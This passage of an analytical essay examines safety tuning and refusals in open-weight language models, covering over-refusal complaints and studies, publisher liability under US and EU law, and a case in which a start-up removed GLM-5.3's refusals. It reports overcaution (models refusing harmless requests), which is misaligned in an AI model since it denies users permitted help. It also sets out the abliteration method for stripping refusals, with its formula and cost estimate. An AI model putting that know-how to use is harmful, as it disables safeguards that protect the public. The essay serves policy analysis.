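The argument has a prudential form and a moral one. On the prudential version, a publisher should add broader safety tuning because it protects the publisher's own reputation. Whether it does depends on whose approval the publisher wants. A company like Nous Research, which set out to build a model with few refusals, might lose admirers by adding more of them. On the moral version, the publisher owes broader tuning to the deployers, hosts and other publishers who would share the blame. This version applies even to a publisher that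 doesn't care about its own reputation, but its defenders have to explain why other people's reputations are the publisher's responsibility.

### The coverage of Mistral 7B

Mistral released Mistral 7B in 2023 by posting a torrent link. Users copy torrent files from one another, so nobody could take the model down from a central site. Paul Röttger, whose team created the XSTest collection for measuring over-refusal, compiled a list of 178 questions and the model's answers. 404 Media drew on this list and its own tests for *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot*. The model readily discussed the benefits of ethnic cleansing and gave instructions for suicide and for killing one's wife. It was also erratic, explaining how to attack a woman in the street, but directing a user to a therapist when he asked how to beat his wife.

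Röttger's main complaint, which was narrower than the headline, was that Mistral had not mentioned safety when it announced the model. It had therefore either run no safety tests or kept the results to itself. He thought a well-funded company had a responsibility to be open about safety "or lack thereof", especially when it offered its model as an alternative to Llama 2, which Meta had designed with safety in mind. He said that if Mistral meant to share an unmoderated model, it should have been explicit about that from the start. Mensch's later defence of the model's permissiveness does not address this complaint.

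Mistral did not reply to 404 Media. After Röttger published his examples, it added the notice that the model had no moderation mechanisms.

The coverage seems to have done Mistral little harm. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 open models and found that European models led adoption in this early period, entirely because of Mistral 7B and its successor Mixtral. Downloads do not show whether cautious companies avoided Mistral's models. But some people liked the model for the same answers that appalled others, and supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible, praised the release.

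### The withdrawals of Gemma and WizardLM-2

In October 2025, Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, was asked whether anyone had accused US senator Marsha Blackburn of rape. It invented an allegation by a state trooper and supplied links to news articles that did not exist. Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive on 30 October, called the answer defamation and told him to shut the model down until Google could control it.

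Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers. Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions and that it had never intended the model for consumers. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, according to *ICYMI in TechCrunch* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office.

Blackburn was not satisfied, and her office published a second letter in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). She pointed out that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. She added that Gemini, Google's closed model, did not invent the allegation, and concluded that Google had knowingly released Gemma without safeguards it already had. The comparison gives her conclusion some support, but Gemini runs on Google's servers, where the company can add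 filters and web searches that it cannot build into downloadable weights.

This case gives little support to broader refusals. The question was lawful, and a voter or a journalist might reasonably ask it. The problem was the false answer, which a publisher can best prevent by training the model to respond "I don't know" when it lacks the information. Training it to refuse every question about politicians and crime would also have stopped the false answer, but people with good reasons to ask would have gotten no answer. Such refusals might not have pleased Blackburn either. She had first raised the problem at a hearing about government pressure on technology companies to silence Americans, and she accused Google of bias against conservatives.

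Google seems to have suffered no lasting loss of adoption. Google's *Gemma 4* invites developers to try the new version in AI Studio, and The Next Web (2026) put the Gemma family's total downloads at more than 400 million in April 2026. Blackburn's second letter had put them at more than 200 million five months earlier.

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia released a model called WizardLM-2, and Microsoft withdrew it within hours, before any outsider had complained. In an apology quoted by Android Authority, the team said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing. According to a news report excerpted on Slashdot, Microsoft's policies required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, and the board tested for problems such as violent or disturbing content. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports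 that several people downloaded the model before Microsoft removed it, then put it back online.

OctoAI had already begun to sell access to WizardLM-2. It reported that the withdrawal caused a surge of interest among people who presumed the model was toxic, and it had the testing company Vijil check. WizardLM-2 passed 98.3% of Vijil's toxicity tests, compared with 89.5% for the base model it was built on. OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result, and the tests covered insults, threats and profanity rather than help with weapons. Even so, Microsoft's attempt to follow its own safety rules apparently gave a fairly polite model a reputation for being toxic.

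### Models with a reputation for refusing too much

Refusing too many requests can also damage a publisher's reputation. After Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, users complained that its safety features were patronizing. The Daily Dot quotes Dwayne Charrington, a web developer, who wanted "a model that doesn't assume the user is trying to commit a crime." Some of Meta's senior leaders and researchers agreed that Llama 2 looked too "safe", according to The Information. Reuters' *Meta plans launch of new AI language model Llama 3 in July* (2024) reports that Meta set out to "loosen up" the next model so that it would at least give context on controversial questions.

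Llama 3 became very popular, and American models took the lead in downloads. Lambert and Brand attribute much of the adoption to the licence and the range of sizes, so the looser tuning may explain only part of it.

OpenAI's gpt-oss had a mixed reception in August 2025. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected complaints about its guardrails in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. One user couldn't get the model to recognise the lyrics of "Gangsta's Paradise", apparently because it was avoiding copyrighted songs. Other commentators praised OpenAI for testing what an attacker could do with the weights. The company's caution therefore improved its standing with people who study safety but hurt it with some users. Refusals didn't cause all of the early disappointment, since Interconnects reports that developers also had trouble running the model properly.

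Mistral has faced this complaint too. In the Hugging Face discussion *Why increase censorship?*, the user notafraud objected that Mistral Small 3 refused to write jokes about stereotypes, though earlier Mistral models would. Some users replied that better standing instructions solved the problem, and one found the model less censored than its predecessors. A few comments are weak evidence about the model, but they show that a publisher known for permissiveness can disappoint its admirers by adding refusals.

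The guardrails that blocked Hugging Face's investigation in July 2026 embarrassed American laboratories more publicly. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, complained that such limits were "only making ourselves less competitive" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Whether the models' tuning or their filters were at fault, Z.ai gained good publicity because its open-weight model did the investigative work instead.

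A month earlier, the administration had used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's guardrails against hacking. Within two months, American laboratories had suffered for guardrails that were too weak or too strict, so a publisher cannot protect its reputation, at least on hacking, simply by making its models refuse more requests.

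### Whether refusals affect adoption

No study seems to isolate the effect of refusals on the adoption of open-weight models. The closest evidence is about what people do mid-conversation.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the randomness in how models generate text to compare what users did after an answer with what they did after a refusal. The comparison was possible because the same model sometimes answers a prompt and sometimes refuses a nearly identical one. He studied logs of conversations with 15 models, including only prompts with at least some sign of risk, and recorded whether the user sent another message after the model's first response.

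Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation, and in the other six it had no clear effect. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 had the largest drop, and the open-weight Vicuna models were also among the most affected. These models are old. Users who abandon one conversation may also come back the next day, and some of those who left may have wanted help that the publisher wanted to withhold.

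Kireyev also cites a study by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on a site where people compare two models' answers. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, against 36% for other answers. Users evidently dislike refusals, but a vote against one answer doesn't show that the user would switch to a different model.

Heavy refusals did not prevent gpt-oss-120b from being widely adopted. The model refused most of the prompts in Nous's RefusalBench. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with a target for its size, and gpt-oss-120b reached roughly 17 to 20 times its target. OpenAI's fame probably helped, and a version that refused less might have done even better.

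Users' reactions also depend on how a model refuses. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial answers the least negative. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that, where refusals were rare, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. A publisher can therefore reduce the damage to its reputation by wording refusals better, without changing what the model refuses.

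### Blame for altered copies

Safety tuning protects a publisher's reputation less when other people can remove it. In October 2026 the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism published tests of more than 130 models, described in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 for refusing terrorists' requests, while a copy with its refusals removed scored about 3. The altered copy's answers described one plan as "clever and concerning" and listed 20 tactics.

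Meta had trained its model to refuse harmful requests, and reporters asked it to comment even though somebody else had undone that training. Meta could at least defend itself by pointing to its safety evaluations, its usage policy and the original model's score. Extra safety tuning may therefore help a publisher answer criticism even when it cannot prevent the coverage.

Extra safety tuning does much less to protect the reputations of hosts. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards, and it wants public repositories to prohibit models whose safeguards have been removed. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face replied that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful" and that some of the recommendations were incompatible with open research. Hugging Face will face this criticism as long as people upload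 altered copies of models like Llama, however carefully Meta tunes the original.

The reputation of open release itself is even harder for one publisher to protect. Anthropic argued in a report that GLM-5.3 was a major risk because anyone could download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review. That reasoning applies to every sufficiently capable open model, including those with better safeguards. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* warns against letting particular concerns lead to the "demonization of open source". Rivals also stand to gain from such a reaction. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that many worries about safety are sincere, but that closed laboratories are commercially vulnerable to cheaper open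 models.

The moral claim is still partly right. A restaurant that poisons its customers also hurts the restaurants next door, which gives it another reason to keep its kitchen clean. But its main duty is to its customers, and it need not drop a harmless dish because the neighbours find it embarrassing. Similarly, if a model's answers help people hurt others, the publisher already has a reason to act, and the reputational damage to other publishers strengthens it. If the answers merely offend, that damage is a much weaker reason to refuse an adult's lawful request.

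### Embarrassment and danger

A publisher that fears bad publicity will pay most attention to answers that look bad in a screenshot. A cruel joke about an ethnic group shocks most readers. A correct answer to a specialised question about growing a virus might be far more dangerous, but few journalists could recognise it. The publisher may therefore train against jokes and controversial opinions while neglecting the items on a severe-harm list. Although 404 Media criticised Mistral, it also called some restrictions on closed models embarrassing, such as Bing's refusal to generate an image of Julius Caesar.

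Yet public criticism can improve a publisher's conduct in areas the law doesn't cover. Mistral disclosed that its model was unmoderated only after Röttger's posts, and no law required it to. With better public measurements, critics could direct this pressure towards real dangers.

*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a ranking of models that combines five tests of whether they refuse harmful requests and answer similar harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. The ranking starts with harms that almost everyone condemns, including some involving weapons, child safety and self-harm. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideology because the right response there is a matter of judgement. Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models locally without separate safety filters, so their scores depend on the weights.

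A publisher that wants a high score gains little by refusing political questions or rude jokes, and it loses points if its model refuses harmless requests. The ranking gives customers a better way to judge a model than a few shocking answers do, although it does not yet cover sexual images made without consent, and a publisher might train its model to do well on the tests without making it much safer.

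### Disclosure and separate versions

Plain disclosure would have met Röttger's complaint with almost no effort. A useful notice would list the safety tests the publisher ran, their results, the kinds of harmful request the model still answers, and a guard model that works well with it. Mistral's 2023 notice did much less, since it gave no test results and came after the release. Unlike a refusal, a notice doesn't stop an honest user from getting an answer. It also gives deployers and hosts most of what a publisher owes them, because they can decide whether to carry the model and which safeguards to add.

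Disclosure does not help people who never see it. A warning that Gemma might invent facts would not have protected Blackburn, because the answer was about her and she had no control over who asked. Google's explanation that Gemma was for developers didn't protect its reputation with her either, and she treated the explanation as an admission of fault. A teenager using a companion app is unlikely to read the notice on the model's download page. Warnings can even attract unwanted attention, as the rush to copy WizardLM-2 suggests.

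A publisher could instead release a tuned model as the default and an untuned one under a separate name. Mistral does something similar with Mistral Small 3, offering a base model alongside the assistant, but the base model needs further training before it is convenient to use. If both versions were ready to use, a novelist could choose the permissive one, while people who never change a default would keep the tuned one.

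Journalists would probably still connect the untuned version with its publisher, just as Blackburn blamed Google for Gemma despite its separate name. An official version would also be easier to find and trust than a stranger's altered copy, which would make casual misuse a little easier. The publisher could reduce both problems by training both versions to refuse requests on its severe-harm list and dropping only the broader refusals from the permissive one. It would then have to describe that version accurately, because a customer who downloads an "untuned" model and is refused also has a fair complaint.

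## How responsibility is divided among publishers, deployers and users

Hartford holds the user responsible for what someone does with a model's answer, and Mensch holds the maker of the application responsible. People who want more safety tuning usually name the publisher. These views conflict less than they seem to, because "responsible" has several meanings.

### Cause, blame, liability and duty

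Suppose a publisher releases a model, a modifier removes its refusals, a host runs the altered copy, and a deployer builds a coding assistant on it. A user then uses the assistant to write ransomware and locks a hospital out of its records.

All five helped to cause the harm, since it would not have happened in this way without them. The same is true of the company that made the chips, so causation alone settles very little about responsibility. Blame depends on what each party knew and intended. The user deserves a great deal of it, and a modifier who advertised the copy to criminals deserves some, but a deployer who had good reason to trust the model may deserve none. Legal liability means that a court would punish a party or make it pay. An employer can be liable for a driver's accident without having done anything wrong, and many blameworthy acts create no legal liability. A duty to prevent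 harm exists before anything goes wrong, just as a lifeguard is responsible for swimmers' safety even when nobody is drowning.

The dispute over safety tuning is about this duty to prevent harm. Hartford tells users that they answer for what they do with a model's output, which is a claim about blame. Even if he is right, a publisher still has to decide what precautions to take.

One party's fault does not necessarily cancel another's. If a pharmacist leaves the poisons cupboard unlocked and a thief uses the poison to kill someone, the thief is guilty of murder and the pharmacist was still careless. Compensation works differently because the victim's family should receive it only once. Courts therefore divide it among the liable parties, although they often let the family collect the full amount from whichever one can pay.

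### Control, foresight, cost and benefit

Four tests help to decide how much responsibility each party has: whether it had the power to stop or change the harmful act (control), what it knew or should have known (foresight), whether it could have reduced the harm without giving up much of value (easy prevention), and whether it gains from the activity that created the risk (benefit). The table has two rows for hosts because storing a file and running a model give a company very different powers.

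| Party | Control | Foresight | Cheap prevention | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Full before release, almost none afterwards | Knows the general dangers but not the user | Testing, disclosure, narrow refusals | Reputation and paying customers |
| Modifier | Over its own changes | High if it removes refusals on purpose | Keeping the refusals that few honest users miss | Recognition, sometimes sales |
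| Host that stores files | Can delete a page but not other people's copies | Sees names and descriptions | Removing models made for abuse | Traffic and subscriptions |
| Host that runs models | Can block a request or close an account | Can see requests if it looks | Filters, logs, identity checks | Fees for use |
| Deployer | Decides who uses the product and how | Knows its users' likely purposes | A filter suited to the product | Sales |
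| User | Full | Knows the purpose | Not doing it | Whatever the crime brings in |

The user meets all four tests, which is why nearly everyone blames the user first. But telling users not to commit crimes stops only those willing to obey, so other parties may still need to take precautions.

After the user, whoever runs the model has the most control. A publisher's control ends on the day of release, and better tuning can't make up for this. Researchers at the University of Waterloo built TamperBench, a tool that simulates attacks on open-weight models' safeguards. The university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports their conclusion that current defences don't seem strong enough to guarantee that a released model stays safe. It is reasonable to ask a publisher to take precautions before release, but not to prevent all misuse.

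Responsibility can fall on different parties depending on the test used. A volunteer who removes a model's refusals has considerable control but gains only thanks, while a publisher may earn millions from a model whose misuse it can no longer affect. Control and foresight seem most relevant to blame, and the ability to prevent harm at low cost seems most relevant to the duty to take precautions. Benefit matters mainly in deciding who should pay, since a company that profits from a risky activity can reasonably bear some of its costs.

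### What toolmakers know and can change

People who want few refusals compare a model to a knife, a hammer or a programming language. Their opponents sometimes prefer a firearm.

| Tool | What the maker knows about a buyer's purpose | What the maker could change |
|---|---|---|
| Knife or hammer | Nothing | A blunt knife or a soft hammer is useless to everyone |
| Programming language | Nothing | Very little, since harmful and harmless programs use the same commands |
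| Firearm | Nothing, though the dealer meets the buyer | Locks, serial numbers, the choice of dealers |
| Open-weight model | Nothing | How the model responds to each kind of request |

A publisher, like a knife-maker, knows little about its users. But a knife-maker can't make a knife that cuts only bread, while a publisher can train a model to help with a bread recipe and refuse to plan a poisoning. This difference matters only when the request reveals its purpose. If a criminal asks for an ordinary email without mentioning that it is for a phishing attack, the publisher is in much the same position as the knife-maker.

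The comparison with firearms fits most use of a model poorly, because guns are made to wound or threaten and people mostly use models for things like homework and computer code, though it does reflect how serious some misuse is. It is more useful for what it suggests about intermediaries. American law requires dealers, who meet the buyers, to check them, and the nearest equivalent for a large model is the host that runs it.

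Gun makers also have unusual legal protection, because in 2005 Congress barred most lawsuits against them over crimes committed with their products. One exception covers makers that knowingly break laws on gun sales, and Mexico tried to use it by alleging that manufacturers had helped dealers supply traffickers. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged this. Gun makers needed a special statute to get this protection, which is relevant to any argument that AI publishers deserve the same treatment.

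### Whether the publisher's duty ends at release

Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Center on AI Governance, says that everyone involved shares responsibility once a model is open. In a statement to Reuters, carried by Carrier Management, she says that laboratories are not responsible for every later misuse but "retain an important duty of care to anticipate foreseeable harms." She adds that they should document risks and supply tools and guidance for reducing them. One of her reasons is that countries vary so much in their capacity to enforce rules. Where the police rarely investigate computer crime, the publisher's precautions may be the only ones in place.

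The opposing view is that responsibility passes to deployers along with the weights. ConductAtlas' *Deployer Responsibility for Downstream Safety* summarises the model card of Mistral Medium 3.5, an open-weight model, as making deployers primarily responsible for safety controls suited to their own use. This fits Mensch's position from 2023. One argument for this view is that deployers know their users better than the publisher does. Another is that if Mistral had to answer for every hospital's choices, it would have to supervise them all or stop releasing weights.

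But a publisher can't meet a duty by handing it to a person it knows nothing about, who may be a swindler. The word "primarily" also allows for a secondary duty, so Mistral's card and Adams's statement may be compatible.

Adams asks for less than many supporters of safety tuning do. Her list does not mention refusals, and a publisher could meet most of it by testing the model, publishing the dangers it found and releasing a guard model. When Reuters asked about developers' responsibilities, Meta pointed to tools like these and to its guide for responsible use. Her view supports a duty to train in a particular refusal only if that refusal prevents a foreseeable harm with little burden. That is easy to defend for refusing to give complete plans for mass-casualty weapons, but much harder for refusing to write malware.

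### Negligence and product liability in the United States

An American who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, broke it and thereby caused the harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for deciding whether someone had been careless. Omitting a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose a filter would cost a host $50,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $10 million theft from 2% to 1%. It would prevent an average loss of $100,000, so leaving it out looks careless. For a publisher, B includes the cost of over-refusal to honest users.

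Causation is often the larger obstacle, because courts may treat a third party's deliberate crime as breaking the causal link between an earlier mistake and the harm. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, makes an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front door can't escape liability for a burglary on the ground that the burglar acted deliberately. By the same reasoning, a publisher that predicted a particular misuse would find it harder to argue that the misuse broke the causal link.

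Under product liability law, a seller can be liable for injuries from a defective product even if it took care. But that law covers products, and a model mostly produces words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had become gravely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product.

A federal judge in Florida took a different approach in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a 14-year-old who killed himself, and allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app, but not over the ideas it expressed. She also let the boy's mother pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of the app. An open-weight publisher could face a similar claim when a deployer builds a harmful product on its model. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals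 court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

Old cases about factory machinery may be the best guide to liability for altered models. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), the owner of a moulding machine had cut a hole in its safety gate, and the machine crushed a worker's hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, because the owner had substantially altered a safe machine. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the same court held that a manufacturer might still have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard. Courts in some other states would also ask whether the manufacturer should have foreseen the alteration.

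If courts treated models in this way, a publisher could argue that somebody else had removed the safeguards, but only if it had trained the model to refuse harmful requests in the first place. Liability law may therefore give publishers a reason to add safety tuning even when they expect people to remove it, although no court has yet settled this for open weights.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation or argue that others were at fault. In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal product-liability claim against AI developers and could treat a deployer that substantially modified a system as its developer.

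### The new European liability rules

Software will clearly count as a product in the EU under the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. This holds whether a customer downloads the software or uses it over the internet, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Information is not a product, and neither is source code by itself. Whether a file of weights alone is a product is open to argument, as is whether it is a "system" under the AI Act.

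The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who posts a retrained model as a hobby is therefore safe from claims under it. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that taking users' personal data in exchange can do so too. It is less clear how the exclusion applies to a company that gives its weights away and earns money by hosting the same model. One could argue that the release is commercial because it advertises the paid service, or that it is not because the downloader pays nothing.

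If a deployer builds a hobbyist's free model into a product it sells, the deployer, not the hobbyist, is liable for defects in the model. This fits the test of benefit, and the deployer is also the one who can test the finished product. According to the European Parliament's summary, online platforms can also be liable for defective products sold through them. This applies mainly when a platform leads customers to think it is the supplier, so a site that plainly stores other people's uploads is unlikely to be covered.

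The Directive also puts into law the point about the pharmacist and the thief. A third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability if a defect in the product also caused the damage. But the injured person has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A court might find a companion app defective if it encouraged suicide. It would be harder to find a general model defective for explaining a flaw in a browser, since security staff use the same explanation to fix the flaw.

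The Directive lets people claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. Businesses can't claim, and purely financial losses aren't covered. Someone who lost savings to a hacker would therefore need another legal route, such as national contract or negligence law, which the Directive leaves in place.

### Why removing refusals falls below the one-third threshold

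The AI Act could in principle make a modifier share a publisher's duties before any harm occurs. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission normally presumes such a change only when the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original model. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a modifier who cannot estimate the original model's training computation should use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

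Removing refusals takes so little computation because it involves hardly any training. In the method called abliteration, someone runs the model on requests it refuses and requests it answers, then subtracts the average internal state for one group from the average for the other. The difference is a direction, r, associated with refusing. If r has length 1, the person can replace a weight matrix W with

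W′ = W − r rᵀ W

so that the matrix no longer writes anything along that direction.

Take GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, and treat it as a systemic-risk model for the sake of the example. The threshold is then about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An estimate for removing the refusals, with invented but generous amounts of text, goes as follows:

1. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.5 × 10¹² here. This is too high, since GLM-5.3 uses only part of its network for each token.
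2. A thousand requests of 200 tokens come to 200,000 tokens, which take about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations.
3. If the modifier repeats the whole process 200 times to find the best version, the total is about 6 × 10¹⁹.

This is roughly one 55,000th of the threshold. The estimate can be checked against the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards, which Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts at about $1,200. If all of that paid for chips that cost $2 an hour and perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, it would buy about 2 × 10²¹ operations. Even this much larger figure is about one 1,500th of the threshold and well below the lower threshold for models without systemic risk.

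The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they exceed the one-third computing threshold. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, calls the threshold an indicative rule of thumb and says the real test is whether the change is significant. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) likewise says that regulators must judge the degree of change case by case. A regulator could therefore argue that removing the refusals from a very dangerous model changes its systemic risk, even if doing so took little computing, though a modifier who relied on the threshold would have a strong reply.

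The amount of computation used to modify a model is a reasonable measure of how much someone has built, but a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. A university that used a lot of computation to retrain a model to write good Welsh could become a provider, while someone who spent an afternoon making it answer questions about nerve agents normally would not. The threshold protects thousands of people who make small, harmless adaptations. The Commission could keep that protection and add a separate rule for modifiers who deliberately remove safeguards from systemic-risk models. If they counted as providers under the present rules, they would take on every systemic-risk obligation, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Most other modifiers who become providers need only document their own changes.

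### What licences and hosts can enforce

A publisher can forbid misuse in a licence. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) applies even to people who run the company's weights on their own machines, and Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires users to obey the law and Meta's usage policy. If a company breaks such terms, the publisher can demand that it stop, end its licence or sue, which can work well if the company can be identified and located and has something to lose.

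A licence works poorly against anyone else. The publisher can't see private use, and ending the licence doesn't delete the file. Someone who received a copy from a stranger may never have agreed to any terms, and lawyers still disagree about whether copyright protects weights. A victim usually can't enforce the licence, since the agreement is between the publisher and the user. Warnings in a model card are weaker still. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that model cards are not enforceable contracts, so listing a use as "out of scope" does not prohibit it.

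A hosted service can enforce its rules much more easily. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid weapons development, malicious hacking and bypassing the company's safeguards, and OpenAI can cut off people who break the rules. Z.ai also has terms for its hosted service, but they don't apply when other people run the weights on their own computers.

Sites that host model files set their own rules. Hugging Face prohibits sexual content involving minors, content meant to harass people and malicious software, among other things. It does not prohibit a model merely because someone has removed its refusals, so a search for such models finds thousands. It can still act against a particular upload, as it did in 2022 when it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which its creator had trained on posts from an extremist message board and then used to post there. Copies remained available elsewhere, but a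 curious person could no longer get the model from the obvious site.

A ban on all altered models would be easy to write, but it would also remove copies that security researchers use. A narrower rule could prohibit pages that advertise a model for crime, or uploads that lack even the refusals on a severe-harm list. To enforce the rule on refusals, Hugging Face would have to test thousands of models, and users could still get the prohibited ones through torrents. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, argues instead for obligations that extend along the supply chain to the companies that run models. There are fewer of these companies, and they can act on each request.

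### GLM-5.3 and Abliteration.ai

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August 2026, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian technology company noze. Six days later Abliteration.ai, a start-up in Palo Alto, launched a version with most of the refusals removed. Wright's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026) reports that the start-up advertised the model for offensive hacking and other tests that competing models refuse. Customers can't download the altered weights. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) explains that Abliteration.ai runs the model itself and sells access, so it both modifies and hosts the model.

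Abliteration's models still refuse two kinds of request. A spokesperson told Wright that they won't produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'* (Wright, 2026) reports that TechCrunch got the service to write code for stealing passwords from Chrome and to help with growing a dangerous pathogen. These limits match none of the usual positions. No federal law required the company to refuse questions about self-harm, so its limits exceed the American legal minimum, but they omit mass-casualty weapons, which come first on most lists of severe harms.

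Z.ai had the clearest warning. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", and the company knew this before it released the weights. Better refusals would have done little to stop Abliteration.ai, whose business is removing them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Anthropic's researchers used abliteration to cut the model's refusal rate to 6%. Z.ai's only technical ways to prevent Abliteration.ai's sale were to train less hacking skill into the model or keep the weights private.

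Z.ai could also have used its licence to regulate smaller sellers. As noze explains, the licence follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word and allows anyone to alter the model and sell the result. But a company that sells access to the model must pass a Z.ai security review if its group's revenue exceeds $10 billion in twelve months. This condition covers the largest cloud companies and exempts start-ups like Abliteration.ai. If it had applied to every seller, Z.ai could have reviewed Abliteration.ai or taken it to court. The paperwork would have burdened many honest small hosts, though, and an anonymous modifier would have ignored the requirement. Z.ai may have wanted the clause mainly for commercial reasons.

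Hugging Face, which stored the original weights, could have prevented very little. If it had refused them, Z.ai could have put them on another site the same day.

Abliteration.ai could have prevented much more, because it handles every request. GLM-5.3 needs far more computing power than most criminals have at home, and the company supplies that power and removes the model's refusals. It could have blocked plans for biological weapons, as it blocks text about self-harm, with little loss to the security testers it says it serves. It could also have checked its customers' identities. According to Fame Systems, the company considers such checks poorly suited to telling legitimate use from abuse. They don't reveal a person's intentions, but a customer who has shown a passport has more reason to worry about being caught.

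Abliteration.ai's website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, describes a tool that lets customers allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate each request, under the slogan "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." A bank that uses the model to test its own systems might find this very useful. The design closely follows Mensch's view and has the same weakness, because a thief would leave the controls off.

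Suppose a customer uses the service to write a password stealer and empties a hundred bank accounts. The customer has committed several crimes and would be the main defendant. Prosecutors could charge Abliteration.ai as an accomplice only if they could show that it meant to help with such a crime, and selling a general service to the public would probably not be enough. Victims might do better with a negligence claim. They could argue that the company advertised the model's willingness to do offensive hacking, that theft was easy to foresee, and that simple checks would have reduced the risk. The company would answer that the thief acted independently and could have used another model, and that the loss was purely financial. American courts often reject negligence claims for such losses.

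A claim against Z.ai would be weaker. The victims would have to show that Z.ai was liable despite the thief's crime and Abliteration.ai's alteration of the model, and then collect money from a company in China. If the thief used the model through a deployer, such as a company reselling access through a chatbot, the deployer could also be liable for its own carelessness. The new European Directive would not help these victims, because their loss was financial and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 before 9 December.

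In practice, the thief might be hard to find. For ordinary access, Abliteration.ai stores technical records of use but not requests or answers, and it does not require standard identity checks. Police who traced the stolen money to the service might learn little about who had written the program. Security firms have a legitimate reason to want this privacy, since their requests can describe weaknesses their clients have not yet fixed. Abliteration.ai could offer it to customers who prove their identity and keep short-lived logs for everyone else.
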